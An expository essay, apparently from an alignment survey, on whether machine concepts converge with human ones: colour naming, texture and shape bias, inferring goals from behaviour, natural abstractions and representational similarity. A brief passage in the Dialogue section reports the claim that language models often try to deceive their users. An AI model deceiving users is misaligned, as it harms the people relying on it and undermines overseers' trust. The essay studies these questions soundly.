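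For example, suppose the robot's owner asks equally often for four cups: dark red, light red, dark blue and light blue. When she thinks of a cup, she is certain whether it is red or blue but only 75% sure whether it is dark or light. The table compares four vocabularies she could use. Lower values of F are better.

| Vocabulary | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | F if β = 2 | F if β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
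| "Cup" for all four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Red" and "blue" | 1 | 1 | −1 | −7 |
| "Dark" and "light" | 1 | 0.19 | 0.62 | −0.51 |
| A word for each cup | 2 | 1.19 | −0.38 | −7.51 |

"Red" and "blue" are no more complex than "dark" and "light", but the robot learns much more from them because they mark a difference the owner is sure about. Giving each cup its own word doubles the complexity and adds only 0.19 bits of accuracy, so that vocabulary is the best of the four only if β is above about 5.3.

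Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the theory on the World Color Survey, in which speakers of 110 languages from non-industrialised societies named 330 colour chips, and on similar data for American English. For each language, they found the β that brought it closest to a theoretically perfect vocabulary. Languages held out when fitting the model fell short of perfection by 0.18 on average. Under a rival theory, which measured complexity by counting common colour words, the average shortfall was 0.70. The boundaries between colours in the perfect vocabularies were also similar to those in the real ones, even though the researchers adjusted only β for each language.

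This pattern doesn't seem to depend on human biology. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021), networks played a game in which one signalled a colour to another. Their vocabularies balanced complexity and accuracy much as human languages do, and this depended on their using discrete symbols rather than continuous signals. The result gives some support to the convergent abstraction hypothesis, which holds that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts.

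Communication alone may not produce human categories. In *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2024) got networks to develop efficient, human-like colour words by combining communication with learning across generations. Neither process alone gave the same result. The information-bottleneck model explains how people divide up the colours they see, but it starts from a map of how similar those colours look to people. A robot whose camera registered different similarities could reach a different division by the same principle.

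### Do language models divide colours as people do?

Imel and Zaslavsky (2025), in *Evolution and compression in LLMs*, first asked 39 language models to name the 330 chips, using 14 English colour words. Most models received each colour as three numbers, for its amounts of red, green and blue. Many did badly, despite being trained on huge amounts of English. Gemini 2.0 and the largest version of Gemma 3 came close to English speakers' naming.

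A model could do well at this by repeating what people have written about colours, so Imel and Zaslavsky ran a second experiment with invented words. It copied a 2013 study in which people learned a random colour vocabulary and passed it on, and it worked like this:

1. The model saw colours paired at random with nonsense words such as "tovo" and "feglu", with six examples for every word in the vocabulary.
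2. It then chose one of those words for each of the 330 chips.
3. A random sample of its answers became the examples for the next "generation", a fresh run of the same model.
4. The process continued for up to 13 generations.

Because each generation sees only a few examples, it has to fill in the rest from its own inductive bias. If the learners follow Bayes' rule and have the same prior beliefs, the vocabularies eventually reflect those beliefs rather than the random starting point. The experiment therefore lets researchers observe a bias that ordinary tests can't separate from the effects of training data.

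Imel and Zaslavsky tried it on four large models that had done fairly well at naming. All four turned the random vocabularies into efficient ones, usually within about four generations. Only Gemini 2.0 ended with vocabularies that covered the same range of complexity as human languages. Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B settled on simpler ones, which fits the finding in *From Tokens to Thoughts* that language models compress categories more aggressively than people do. Shifting every boundary in the final vocabularies along the spectrum made Gemini's clearly less efficient, which suggests that its boundaries were well placed. The results for the other three models were less conclusive.

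The simpler vocabularies may reflect weak learning from the prompt as much as a different bias. With 14 words, a model had to use 84 examples at once, and only Gemini could sometimes give the right words even for colours labelled in the prompt. All four models are now old, so their ranking matters less than the method.

Training data may also have influenced the experiment's results. The prompts called the three numbers "features" and never mentioned colour, but people often write colours as three numbers online, so a model might have recognised them. Imel and Zaslavsky also tried Gemini on circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line inside them. It struggled when given only the numbers for size and angle, which are unlikely to mean anything in text. When given pictures, it developed tidy categories over the generations. Gemini seems to have a general bias toward regular categories,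 but its preference for human colour categories could still come partly from what people have written.

### What a designer puts into a machine

*Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) describes how people look for causes and generalise from a few cases, while statistical learning systems mostly pick up correlations from large amounts of data. The correlations a system picks up depend on how its designers built and trained it, and colour naming provides some evidence about the effects of both choices.

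In Imel and Zaslavsky's first experiment, larger models usually named colours more like English speakers, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama did poorly. Later training mattered at least as much as size. The researchers tested saved versions of one model, Olmo 2 32B, and found that agreement with English hardly rose during training on up to 6 trillion tokens of general text. Agreement then jumped within 1,000 steps of starting a second stage, which used selected data that included examples of following instructions. The second stage changed several things about the data at once, so it isn't clear which change caused the jump.

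Showing the models images of the chips made less difference than one might expect. It helped smaller models but not the larger ones, some of which did worse. All the models tested also did badly when given colours in coordinates designed so that distances match the differences people see, probably because they have seen far more colours written as red, green and blue.

*Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested models that combine a vision system with a language model. The models' names for typical colours agreed well with people's, but agreement was much lower for other colours. The models used 21 common colour terms, whereas studies of people find 11 basic ones. They performed much better in English and Chinese than in other languages, which reflects their training data. The architecture of the language component also affected which names the models chose, independently of how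 they processed the image.

### Texture and shape

Researchers have spent longer investigating which of these choices matters in image classifiers. Geirhos and Michaelis (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. ResNet-50 is a convolutional neural network (CNN), a design that processes an image by combining information from small patches. Given a picture of a cat covered in elephant skin, its top answer was "Indian elephant", with 64% confidence, whereas people mostly go by shape. When the researchers trained the same architecture on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, it learned to rely on shape. This suggested that the difference came from the data rather than the architecture.

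If the robot judged objects by their texture, it might treat a porcelain cup painted to look like wood as a sturdy wooden one.

Researchers usually measure shape bias with pictures like the elephant-skinned cat, using the formula

shape bias = *N*(shape) / (*N*(shape) + *N*(texture))

where *N*(shape) and *N*(texture) are the numbers of pictures that a model classifies by shape and by texture. A standard ResNet-50 goes by texture in 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). But the texture in these pictures also covers the background, which gives it more space than the shape. Removing it from the background raised the scores of ordinary models about as much as training on altered textures had. The higher scores after retraining therefore don't prove that a model has learned to see whole shapes.

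Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found further problems. The formula gives the same score to a model that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures as to one that recognises 80% and 20%. Many of the pictures are also hard for people to read. People's agreement about the textures was only 0.29, on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.73 for the shapes. The score also depends on which answers a model may give. When the CNNs in the study could use any of their usual labels, they identified 4% of shapes and 21% of textures on average. When they could choose only from the test's categories, they identified 20% and 30%. Putting those averages into the formula gives a shape bias of 16% in the first case and 40% in the second.

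*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) instead removes one kind of information at a time and measures how much accuracy falls, in several classifiers and twenty people. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its normal accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when the researchers cut each picture into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the squares, which destroys the overall outline. With a six-by-six grid, which also breaks up smaller parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. So the network seems to depend mainly on small pieces of shape, such as the contour of an ear. The same architecture with a modern training recipe kept 62% in the six-by-six test, which supports the view that training matters a great deal.

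The features that models relied on also varied with the type of image. Burgert and colleagues found that models for everyday photographs relied most on shape, those for medical images on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. Relying on colour or texture is reasonable for these images. Texture may be the best evidence of what is growing in a field, for example, so making a classifier more human-like could make it less accurate.

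Researchers still disagree about whether to call standard classifiers texture-biased. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) again reported that they rely more on texture than on shape, and that using language to guide training shifted them toward shape. That study used conflicting pictures, which have the drawbacks already described. But Burgert and colleagues, using a different method, also found that models trained on images and text together came closest to people, so the effect of the training objective seems fairly secure. The order of the training data may matter too. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports that classifiers relied more on shape when their training images followed the course of human visual development, though it measured this with the same disputed formula.

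### A classifier modelled on eye movements

If training a classifier on still pictures makes it see differently from people, a designer might change how the pictures are presented to it. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) pointed out that people never see an object as one fixed image, because their eyes jitter constantly and they see less detail and colour away from the centre of vision. The researchers built a classifier that takes in four versions of each picture at once, at resolutions from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, each with small random shifts and changes in contrast and colour. It also combines predictions from several internal layers in a way that prevents any one layer from dominating.

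Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested their classifier with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people still see the same object but a classifier labels it differently. These are a demanding test of concept alignment because an attacker looks for cases where the machine and people disagree. They reported that under attack, the classifier correctly labeled about 72% of pictures from CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, and 48% from the hundred-category CIFAR-100. When they altered pictures to change the classifier's answer, the changes also looked meaningful to people. They proposed that if successful attacks on a model usually look meaningful to people, the model will also be robust.

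The robustness did not hold up under more effective attacks. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the classifier with the published code, which gave slightly lower starting figures. Their attacks reduced its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Some of the successful attacks still made changes that people could interpret, such as giving a cat the features of a dog. A machine can therefore respond to recognisable features and still draw its boundaries where no person would. This was only one design, but it is a reason not to assume that copying part of human vision will reproduce human concepts.

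### When a learner ignores human limits

A machine that doesn't share people's limits can still allow for them. If it doesn't, it may misread what people want. People often plan with a simplified picture of their situation, called a construal, because tracking every detail takes too much effort. In a 2023 paper, Rane and colleagues worked out what happens when a machine assumes that people take every detail into account.

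In their example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a local bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard, and the only way in is through an unlocked building. If Alice thinks all the buildings are locked, she will go to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the way in will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The usual method for inferring goals from behaviour is inverse reinforcement learning. It describes the town by a function *T*, which gives the result of each possible action, and Alice's goals by a reward function *R*. For each candidate *R*, it works out how someone who knew *T* would probably act, and multiplies together the probabilities of the steps Alice took. This gives P(ζ | *R*), the probability of her route ζ. Bayes' rule then gives

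P(*R* | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*) P(*R*)

Rane and colleagues let Alice plan with a simplified town *T*′, in which, for instance, every building is solid. The observer considers each combination of goals and construal, and works out how someone with those goals would act if the town really were like *T*′:

P(*R*, *T*′ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | *R*, *T*′) P(*R*, *T*′)

Adding up the probabilities for each possible *R* gives the observer's beliefs about what Alice wants.

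A simplified version with three trips shows how much this can matter. On the first trip, the bakery is directly accessible and Alice goes there. On the other two, the bakery is in the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. Suppose people go where their preferences and construal predict 95% of the time, and all four combinations of preferences and construal start out equally likely.

| Alice prefers | Knows about the unlocked buildings | Probability of her three choices |
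|---|---|---|
| Bakery | yes | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
| Bakery | no | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857 |
| Fast food | yes | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| Fast food | no | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |

An observer who assumes Alice knows about the buildings compares only the first and third rows and gives the bakery a 5% chance of being her favourite. One who considers all four rows gives it about 90%. The researchers' simulations, which used full routes through small mazes, showed the same pattern. The standard method confidently inferred the wrong goal, while the joint method found the right one even though the simulated person had reached it on only one trip out of three.

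The researchers then showed 100 people the same routes in four scenarios, and asked which goal each traveller preferred and whether the traveller knew about the shortcuts. In three scenarios, 98% or 99% of participants identified the preferred goal. In the hard scenario, where the traveller did not know about the shortcuts and could seldom reach the better goal, 70% did. People's answers correlated with the joint model's at 0.970 and with the standard model's at 0.757.

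These correlations come from only four scenarios, so they are weak evidence that people reason as the joint model does. The instructions also told participants that travellers might overlook shortcuts, a possibility that people watching a stranger would have to think of themselves. The 70% is more informative, because most participants correctly judged a case that the standard method got confidently wrong. But nearly a third made the same mistake, even with the hint about shortcuts.

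Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how far apart the two methods can end up, measured by how well a machine following each one would do in the real town:

gap ≤ γ *R*ₘₐₓ / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between *T* and *T*′)

Here *R*ₘₐₓ is the size of the largest reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the future counts compared with the present. γ/(1 − γ)² is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99, so the possible loss from ignoring a person's construal rises steeply as long-term results matter more. The formula gives the worst-case error rather than the usual one.

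In practice, it is hard to know which simplifications to consider. The mazes involved only two, and the researchers supplied both. A machine in real use would have to consider a vast number of things that someone might have overlooked. Someone who doesn't apply for financial support, for example, may not want it, may not know it exists, or may wrongly believe that they don't qualify.

### What a designer can change

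Designers can't remove people's limits, but they can make a machine take account of them or give it similar ones.

| Constraint | What it does to a concept | What a designer can change |
|---|---|---|
| People's limited time | Favours concepts that people can learn from a few cases | Not the limit, but meta-learning can prepare a machine to learn from few examples |
| People's limited computation | Leaves out details that aren't worth the effort | Not the limit, but a machine can infer what a person has left out |
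| People's limited communication | Favours concepts that fit a small, shared vocabulary | Not the limit, but machines can also communicate in discrete symbols |
| Training data | Makes some cues more useful than others, such as texture in aerial images | Yes, where suitable data exist |
| Objective | Rewards some distinctions more than others; training with language moves image classifiers closer to people | Yes |
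| Architecture | Makes some patterns easier to learn than others | Yes, but copying human vision may not produce human concepts |
| Senses | Limit which differences a machine can detect | Yes, though adding images didn't improve colour naming in larger models |
| Scale | Usually brings colour naming closer to that of English speakers, with exceptions | Yes, at a cost |

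## What reasons are there to expect concepts to converge?

People and machines start with different inductive biases, but they share a world and face some of the same problems. Several researchers think this is enough to give them many of the same concepts. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky extended the idea to intelligent aliens in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argued that people could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both sides would think in similar ways, though he called his arguments "very weak".

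### Minsky's aliens

Minsky's first argument is that every problem-solver has limited space, time and materials, so it needs efficient ways to represent its situation. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion (2⁵⁰) subsets of them. A mind that stored only whole scenes would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. Dividing scenes into objects lets a mind apply what it learned about a cup in one kitchen to a cup in another. Minsky thought aliens would similarly need a concept of a goal to manage their time.

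His second argument is that useful ideas are sparse. Some are much simpler than anything else that could do the same job, so almost any search will find them first. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow examined the simplest Turing machines, which are minimal computers that follow a short list of rules. Most of the first few thousand stopped, erased their input or got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all counted, by repeatedly making a string of symbols longer by one.

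Arithmetic is also hard to alter slightly. Someone who tries to leave out the number 4 must find another answer to 2 + 2. If the answer is 5, then 5 is even, and so are 7 and 9. Once everything is consistent again, the numbers have the same properties as before under new names. Treating 139 and 145 as the same number makes 6 equal to 0 and 4 + 5 equal to 3, which is no use for counting. A system with three signs instead of two, in which equal amounts of all three cancel out, turns out to be the complex numbers in another notation. This arguably helps Minsky's case, even though he looked for such numbers as a schoolboy and later wrongly concluded that they don't exist.

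Every physical machine has limited resources, as the economic argument assumes, but its limits can be very different from a person's. As Griffiths pointed out, a computer can store far more than a person and copy it exactly, so it has less need of people's shortcuts. Minsky admitted that he couldn't prove that every intelligent problem-solver must use goals as people do, but he knew of no equally powerful alternative. The argument also supports convergence only on very general concepts. A robot that divides the kitchen into objects might still count the wrong ones as "fragile".

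Sparseness is convincing for arithmetic but much less so for everyday concepts. "Glass" and "thin" are equally simple for the household robot, and they agree about all eight of the objects its owner has labelled, but they are different concepts. Goodman's "grue" showed that which of two meanings is simpler depends on the terms a speaker starts with. This weakens Minsky's argument that people needn't worry about "green" meaning different things to two speakers, because one meaning would be far more complicated and both speakers would learn the simpler one. Which Turing machines are simplest also depends on the notation, and Minsky searched in only one, though it is hard to imagine a workable notation in which counting is difficult.

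Minsky expected sparseness to fail for complicated things, which can vary in many ways. He also warned that people are bad at judging which of their ideas are simple. For example, standing on two feet feels easy only because the brain machinery that does it is hidden from us.

### Does the world supply the concepts?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth looks for the source of shared concepts in the physical world. An abstraction, in his sense, is a summary of a system that leaves out most of the detail but keeps what is useful for prediction. His natural abstraction hypothesis, as he set it out in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, makes three claims:

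1. **The world abstracts well.** The information about a system that matters far away from it is usually much simpler than the system itself. A gear contains a huge number of atoms, but its angle of rotation is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.
2. **People use these abstractions.** The simple summaries are the concepts of everyday thought and language, such as "tree" and "car".
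3. **Other minds converge on them.** Many different kinds of mind will learn approximately the same summaries.

The first two claims are empirical. Wentworth hoped to support the third partly with theorems. He proposed to simulate physical systems in detail, calculate what information survives at a distance, and check whether people recognise it as one of their concepts. He would then train several kinds of learner on the same simulation and see whether they found the same information.

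*The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) gives the example of a gas in a box. Each time two molecules collide, any uncertainty about their speeds grows. Before long, an observer who was even slightly unsure at the start has lost all useful information except the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box. This is as true for a superintelligence as for a person. Anyone who wants to predict the gas will therefore need those three quantities or something equivalent, such as temperature in place of energy.

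The gas is an unusually favourable case for convergence, because chaos destroys the details that a summary leaves out. A cup's painted pattern and chipped rim can still matter years later, so it is less obvious which summary of a cup every mind would need.

### When can one mind translate another's concepts?

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a theorem about two minds that predict the same observations but explain them differently. Each mind explains its observations with latent variables, which are quantities it infers but doesn't observe. The theorem identifies the latent variables that one mind can be sure of finding in the other.

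Suppose the robot's owner buys cups in boxes of two. The cups in a box are either both thin or both thick, and each cup is red or blue at random. The owner thinks of each box as thin or thick, and this is the owner's latent variable, Λ. Call the first cup *X*₁ and the second *X*₂. Λ is a natural latent because it meets two conditions.

The first is mediation. Once someone knows that a box is thin, seeing one cup tells them nothing more about the other:

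P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = P(*X*₁ | Λ) P(*X*₂ | Λ)

The second is redundancy. Either cup alone is enough to work out whether the box is thin:

Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

"Both cups are red" fails the second condition, because someone who sees one red cup can't tell whether it is true.

Now suppose the robot classifies boxes by factory rather than by thickness. It believes that there are three factories, and that A and B make thin cups while C makes thick ones. It expects each possible box as often as the owner does, and its latent variable also satisfies mediation. The theorem guarantees that the robot's latent variable determines the owner's. Here, A and B translate as "thin" and C as "thick".

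Each cup reveals whether the box is thin, so the two cups share this information. If the robot's latent variable explains everything the cups have in common, it must contain that information too. The argument works for any latent variable that satisfies mediation, however strange.

Natural latents are also the only latent variables with this guarantee. The robot could use a complete description of the first cup as its latent variable, since someone with that description learns nothing more about the second cup by looking at the first again. It could also use a complete description of the second cup. The owner can be sure of recovering her concept from either description only if each cup alone reveals it, which is the redundancy condition.

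The guarantee holds in only one direction. The owner can translate the robot's "factory A" as "thin", but the robot can't tell from her "thin" whether the factory was A or B. If both latent variables are natural, each determines the other, so they differ only in name.

The theorem assumes that the two minds already make the same predictions and agree on how to divide what they see into parts. Blackwell and Dubins's result on merging opinions describes one way their predictions could come to agree. But even if "glass" and "thin" were both natural latents, the robot couldn't use the theorem to work out which one the owner calls "fragile". Wentworth and Lorell accept that speakers would still have to work out which words go with which latent variables. The theorem also doesn't imply that the translation is short or easy to find.

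A natural latent may not exist at all. An exact one exists only if something can always be determined from either part alone and accounts for everything the parts have in common. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, also from 2025, approaches the problem by studying ways of encoding data. According to *elementary condensation*, its conclusion is roughly that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on the concepts in it.

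### A coin in two batches

Most interesting natural latents, such as the unknown bias of a coin, are only approximate. Suppose someone flips the coin in two equal batches. Once an observer knows the bias, seeing one batch doesn't help them predict the other, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy holds only approximately, because each batch gives only an estimate of the bias. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.7, the standard error of the estimate after *n* flips is √(0.7 × 0.3 / *n*).

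With 1,000 flips, the standard error of the estimated bias is about 0.0145, so two people who each saw a separate batch would have nearly the same estimate. With 10 flips, it is 0.145. One person could easily see six heads and the other nine, so 10 flips wouldn't reliably reveal the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell calculated the error for a simpler concept, which is roughly whether the coin landed heads more often than tails. They assumed that every bias was equally likely at the start. With 1,000 flips in each batch, seeing one batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer for the other, mostly because of coins that are nearly fair. The theorem's limit on the total error is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

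0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits

Anyone who knows the bias can therefore nearly always tell which side came up more often. The same calculation for batches of 10 gives a redundancy error of about 0.52 bits and a limit of 1.04 bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question contains at most 1 bit, so this limit guarantees nothing. (A tighter argument for this example halves the limit.)

How an observer divides the data also matters. If each flip counted as a separate part, the bias would fail the redundancy condition badly, since a single flip reveals very little about it.

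### Similar pressures, similar concepts

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, published in May 2026, explains shared concepts by analogy with evolution. Sharks and dolphins have very different ancestors but similar bodies, because both need to swim fast without wasting energy. In the same way, learners may form similar concepts when they have similar data and goals and face similar pressures. The most widespread pressure is to save computation. Describing an apple atom by atom would take around 10²⁵ quantities, but its position, its momentum and a few others are often enough to predict what it will do.

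Evolution also suggests how this agreement could fail. A shark's shape depends on its having a spine, and squid, which hunt in the same sea without one, look nothing like sharks. Concepts might likewise depend on some feature of the learner, and diverge when that feature or the pressure on the learner changes. For example, standard image classifiers agree with people about ordinary photographs but not about adversarial examples. The essay credits the design of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's classifier with bringing its concepts closer to people's. But stronger attacks overcame most of that classifier's robustness, so the case is better evidence that the agreement is fragile than that a design change can secure it.

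Both hypotheses predict that similar learners will converge, so it is hard to tell the hypotheses apart using today's models. Wentworth and Lorell cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that AI models are converging on a common representation of the world, as evidence of convergence. But if those models have similar designs and learned from similar data, either hypothesis could explain their agreement. A better test would use learners with very different data, goals and designs.

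One commenter on the essay replied that the important pressures are almost universal, since nearly every learner needs to predict well without using too much time or memory. If concepts converge under those pressures alone, the two hypotheses differ very little. Another commenter objected that whether things form a natural group depends on how one measures similarity. Colours that are close when described by their amounts of red, green and blue may be far apart when described by hue, saturation and lightness. A defender answered with the example of a set of points drawn from two sources and then warped until no clusters were visible. The shortest description of the points still involves two sources, whichever coordinates one uses. This argument works only when the data contain such a structure, and the vases with bell-curve heights and shades had none.

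### Do concepts depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that minds share concepts almost entirely because the minds are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept "blue", and someone who has never encountered a laptop won't have a concept of one. The essay uses a simple game to argue that concepts also depend on memory and goals.

The game has a six-by-six grid of black and white squares. A player moves a cursor around the grid and can flip the colour of the square under it. Player A scores a point for each black square in the top half and each white square in the bottom half. With plenty of memory, it could follow a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares without forming the concept "top half". If its program has to be short, it will probably need that concept. Player B scores for black squares in the central four-by-four block and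 white squares around the rim. With the same limit on its program, it will need "centre" and "rim" instead. The players see the grid in the same way, but they want the same colour on only 18 of the 36 squares.

This prediction is plausible, but it comes from a thought experiment, not from results on trained systems. The essay concludes that for any abstraction, someone could design a system that lacks it. If the natural abstraction hypothesis covers only systems with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals, it is close to the claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

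A defender replied that the hypothesis is about minds with general abilities. On this view, each environment offers a definite set of natural abstractions. A limited system uses some of them, and a more capable one can pick up the others when it needs them. People can't see infrared or radio waves, but they formed concepts of both as their abilities grew. A system could manage without natural abstractions, but only with an enormous amount of computation or data. Another commenter proposed putting both players on the same board. Player A would then have to predict which squares player B would flip, so it would need the concepts "centre" and "rim" as well.

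These replies defend the hypothesis by weakening its claims about limited machines. It now predicts only that a sufficiently capable robot could acquire its owner's concepts, not that a household robot will share them. Even people, who are general learners, needed years of study to understand the dances that honeybees use to tell one another where food is. The weaker hypothesis would still be wrong if general-purpose systems with different goals failed to converge, or if their concepts varied continuously instead of coming from a definite set.

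### From solid objects to "good"

*Abstractions are not Natural* doesn't single out any concepts that all minds should share. The other positions give more specific predictions. Yudkowsky's predictions come from a comment on Wentworth's essay *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*.

| Kind of concept | Natural abstraction hypothesis | Convergent abstraction hypothesis | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|---|
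| Solid objects, electrons and other parts of nature | Widely shared | Basic ones shared by minds in the same physical world | Some overlap likely |
| Containers, tools and obstacles | Mostly shared | Shared by minds that act at a similar scale and in similar surroundings | Less overlap, because these concepts depend on what a mind can do |
| Money, smiles and promises | Mostly shared | More likely to be shared by minds that study people or learn from their data | – |
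| "Good" | Supporters disagree | May overlap in most cases but come apart under pressure | Much less overlap, because human values depend on how human minds work |

Yudkowsky mainly distinguishes concepts that describe the world from those that depend on the mind using them. Whether an explanation is "easy to understand", for example, depends partly on who is trying to understand it. A machine might have no concept of effort, and so no general concept of easiness. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* made the same point about "love" and "humour", which may come naturally to people but not to a machine with a different kind of mind.

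The disagreement matters in practice because, Wentworth argues, a machine that can't reliably represent human concepts can't reliably follow instructions or care about human values. He puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right in this disagreement at 10–20%. Yudkowsky suspects that they disagree more about whether developers could make a machine pursue a chosen goal, even if it had the right concept.

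One reason to expect convergence is that a machine that predicts human behaviour well will need some concept of what people value, because what people value affects how they behave. The machine could have this concept without sharing the values, much as a person can learn what a honeybee looks for in a flower without wanting nectar.

In *Dialogue* (2026), davidad and Gabriel Alfour debated whether "good" is a natural abstraction. davidad believes that leading language models learned it sometime between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5. He thinks the most efficient way for a model to become good at strategy involves learning nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and making them more coherent. Alfour thinks that neither people nor machines have found such a concept. He argues that if they had, it should help settle questions such as how to write a better constitution or what someone with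 power over everyone else should do. He says that people's moral judgements fail badly outside familiar situations and that language models contradict themselves when the prompt changes.

davidad agrees that models often try to deceive their users. He compares them to a student who has understood calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam. His confidence comes largely from long conversations with the models, which is weak evidence because, as Alfour warns, such conversations can change how the person thinks as well. Some supporters of natural abstractions also doubt davidad's conclusion. One commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* guesses that "good" is not a concept that different kinds of agents will reliably share.

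Claude Opus 3 has led some people to think that training can find a general concept of goodness. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* leaves this open. It allows that the model may be genuinely good, but warns that its concept of goodness could match people's in most situations and still fail when a powerful system optimises for it. The two concepts could agree on every question people normally ask but differ on decisions that only a very powerful system would face.

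## Do AI models converge with one another?

Researchers can't test Minsky's arguments on aliens, but they can give two neural networks the same items and measure how similarly the networks arrange them internally, which is called representational alignment. If these arrangements become more alike as networks with different designs and training data improve, that is some evidence that the world leads learners to the same concepts.

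### How to compare two networks

One network may encode a picture as 768 numbers and another as 4,096, and the fifth number in one need not correspond to the fifth in the other. Researchers therefore compare how each network relates items to one another. Suppose networks A and B both encode each of six household objects as a single number.

| Object | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 0 | 0 |
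| Porcelain cup | 1 | 1 |
| Iron casserole | 10 | 20 |
| Iron dumbbell | 11 | 21 |
| Rubber ball | 20 | 10 |
| Plastic tub | 21 | 11 |

Both networks put the same objects in pairs, but B has the iron pair where A has the ball and the tub.

One common measure is mutual *k*-nearest-neighbour overlap, or neighbour overlap for short. For each item, it takes the *k* nearest items in each network and works out what fraction of them the two networks have in common. The score is the average of this fraction over all the items:

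overlap = average over items *i* of |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*

where N_A(*i*) and N_B(*i*) are the sets of *k* nearest neighbours of item *i*. With *k* = 1, the score for A and B is 1, because every object has the same nearest neighbour in both. With *k* = 2, it falls to 0.5. The wine glass's second neighbour, for instance, is the casserole in A but the ball in B.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole layout. For each network, it makes a table of the similarity between every two items. When each item has only one number, the similarity is the product of the two items' positions, measured from the average position. (For longer lists, it multiplies the corresponding numbers and adds up the results.) If *a* and *b* are matching entries in the two tables, then

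CKA = Σ*ab* / (√Σ*a*² × √Σ*b*²)

A score of 1 means the two layouts are the same apart from rotation and scale. A and B score only 0.25, because they place four of the six objects differently. So the two networks match perfectly on one measure and poorly on another.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different objectives and learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, so a network that learns enough from either should end up with a similar model of that world.

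Among 78 image models, those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while the weaker ones differed more from one another. A second comparison, between image models and language models, used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. It tested whether pictures that were neighbours in an image model had captions that were neighbours in a language model. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those in the image models.

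The highest overlap was still only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference. They also tried CKA, which showed only a very weak trend even among models of the same kind. They preferred neighbour overlap because CKA also counts similarities between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, and those similarities may not matter.

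"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives a mathematical argument for convergence that assumes each kind of data preserves all the information about the events behind it. The paper acknowledges that real data don't. A caption can't fully convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, and it is hard to imagine a picture that means "I believe in the freedom of speech". The paper also warns that models might be growing alike partly because researchers try to make them resemble people and build them to suit the same hardware.

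### How much agreement is due to chance?

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated.

The first is width, the length of the list of numbers that encodes each item. When the lists are long and the items few, some patterns match by accident, so the CKA of unrelated representations rises with width. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give a formula for the average score after someone randomly mismatches the items:

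chance CKA = √(*e*_A × *e*_B) / (*n* − 1)

Here *n* is the number of items, and *e* is a network's effective dimension, roughly the number of independent ways its representations of the items vary. With 1,024 items, chance CKA is about 0.01 if both effective dimensions are 10, and about 0.2 if both are 200. Networks A and B each have one dimension and represent six objects, so their chance CKA is also 0.2, and their score of 0.25 is barely above chance.

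For neighbour overlap, the chance score is *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 1%.

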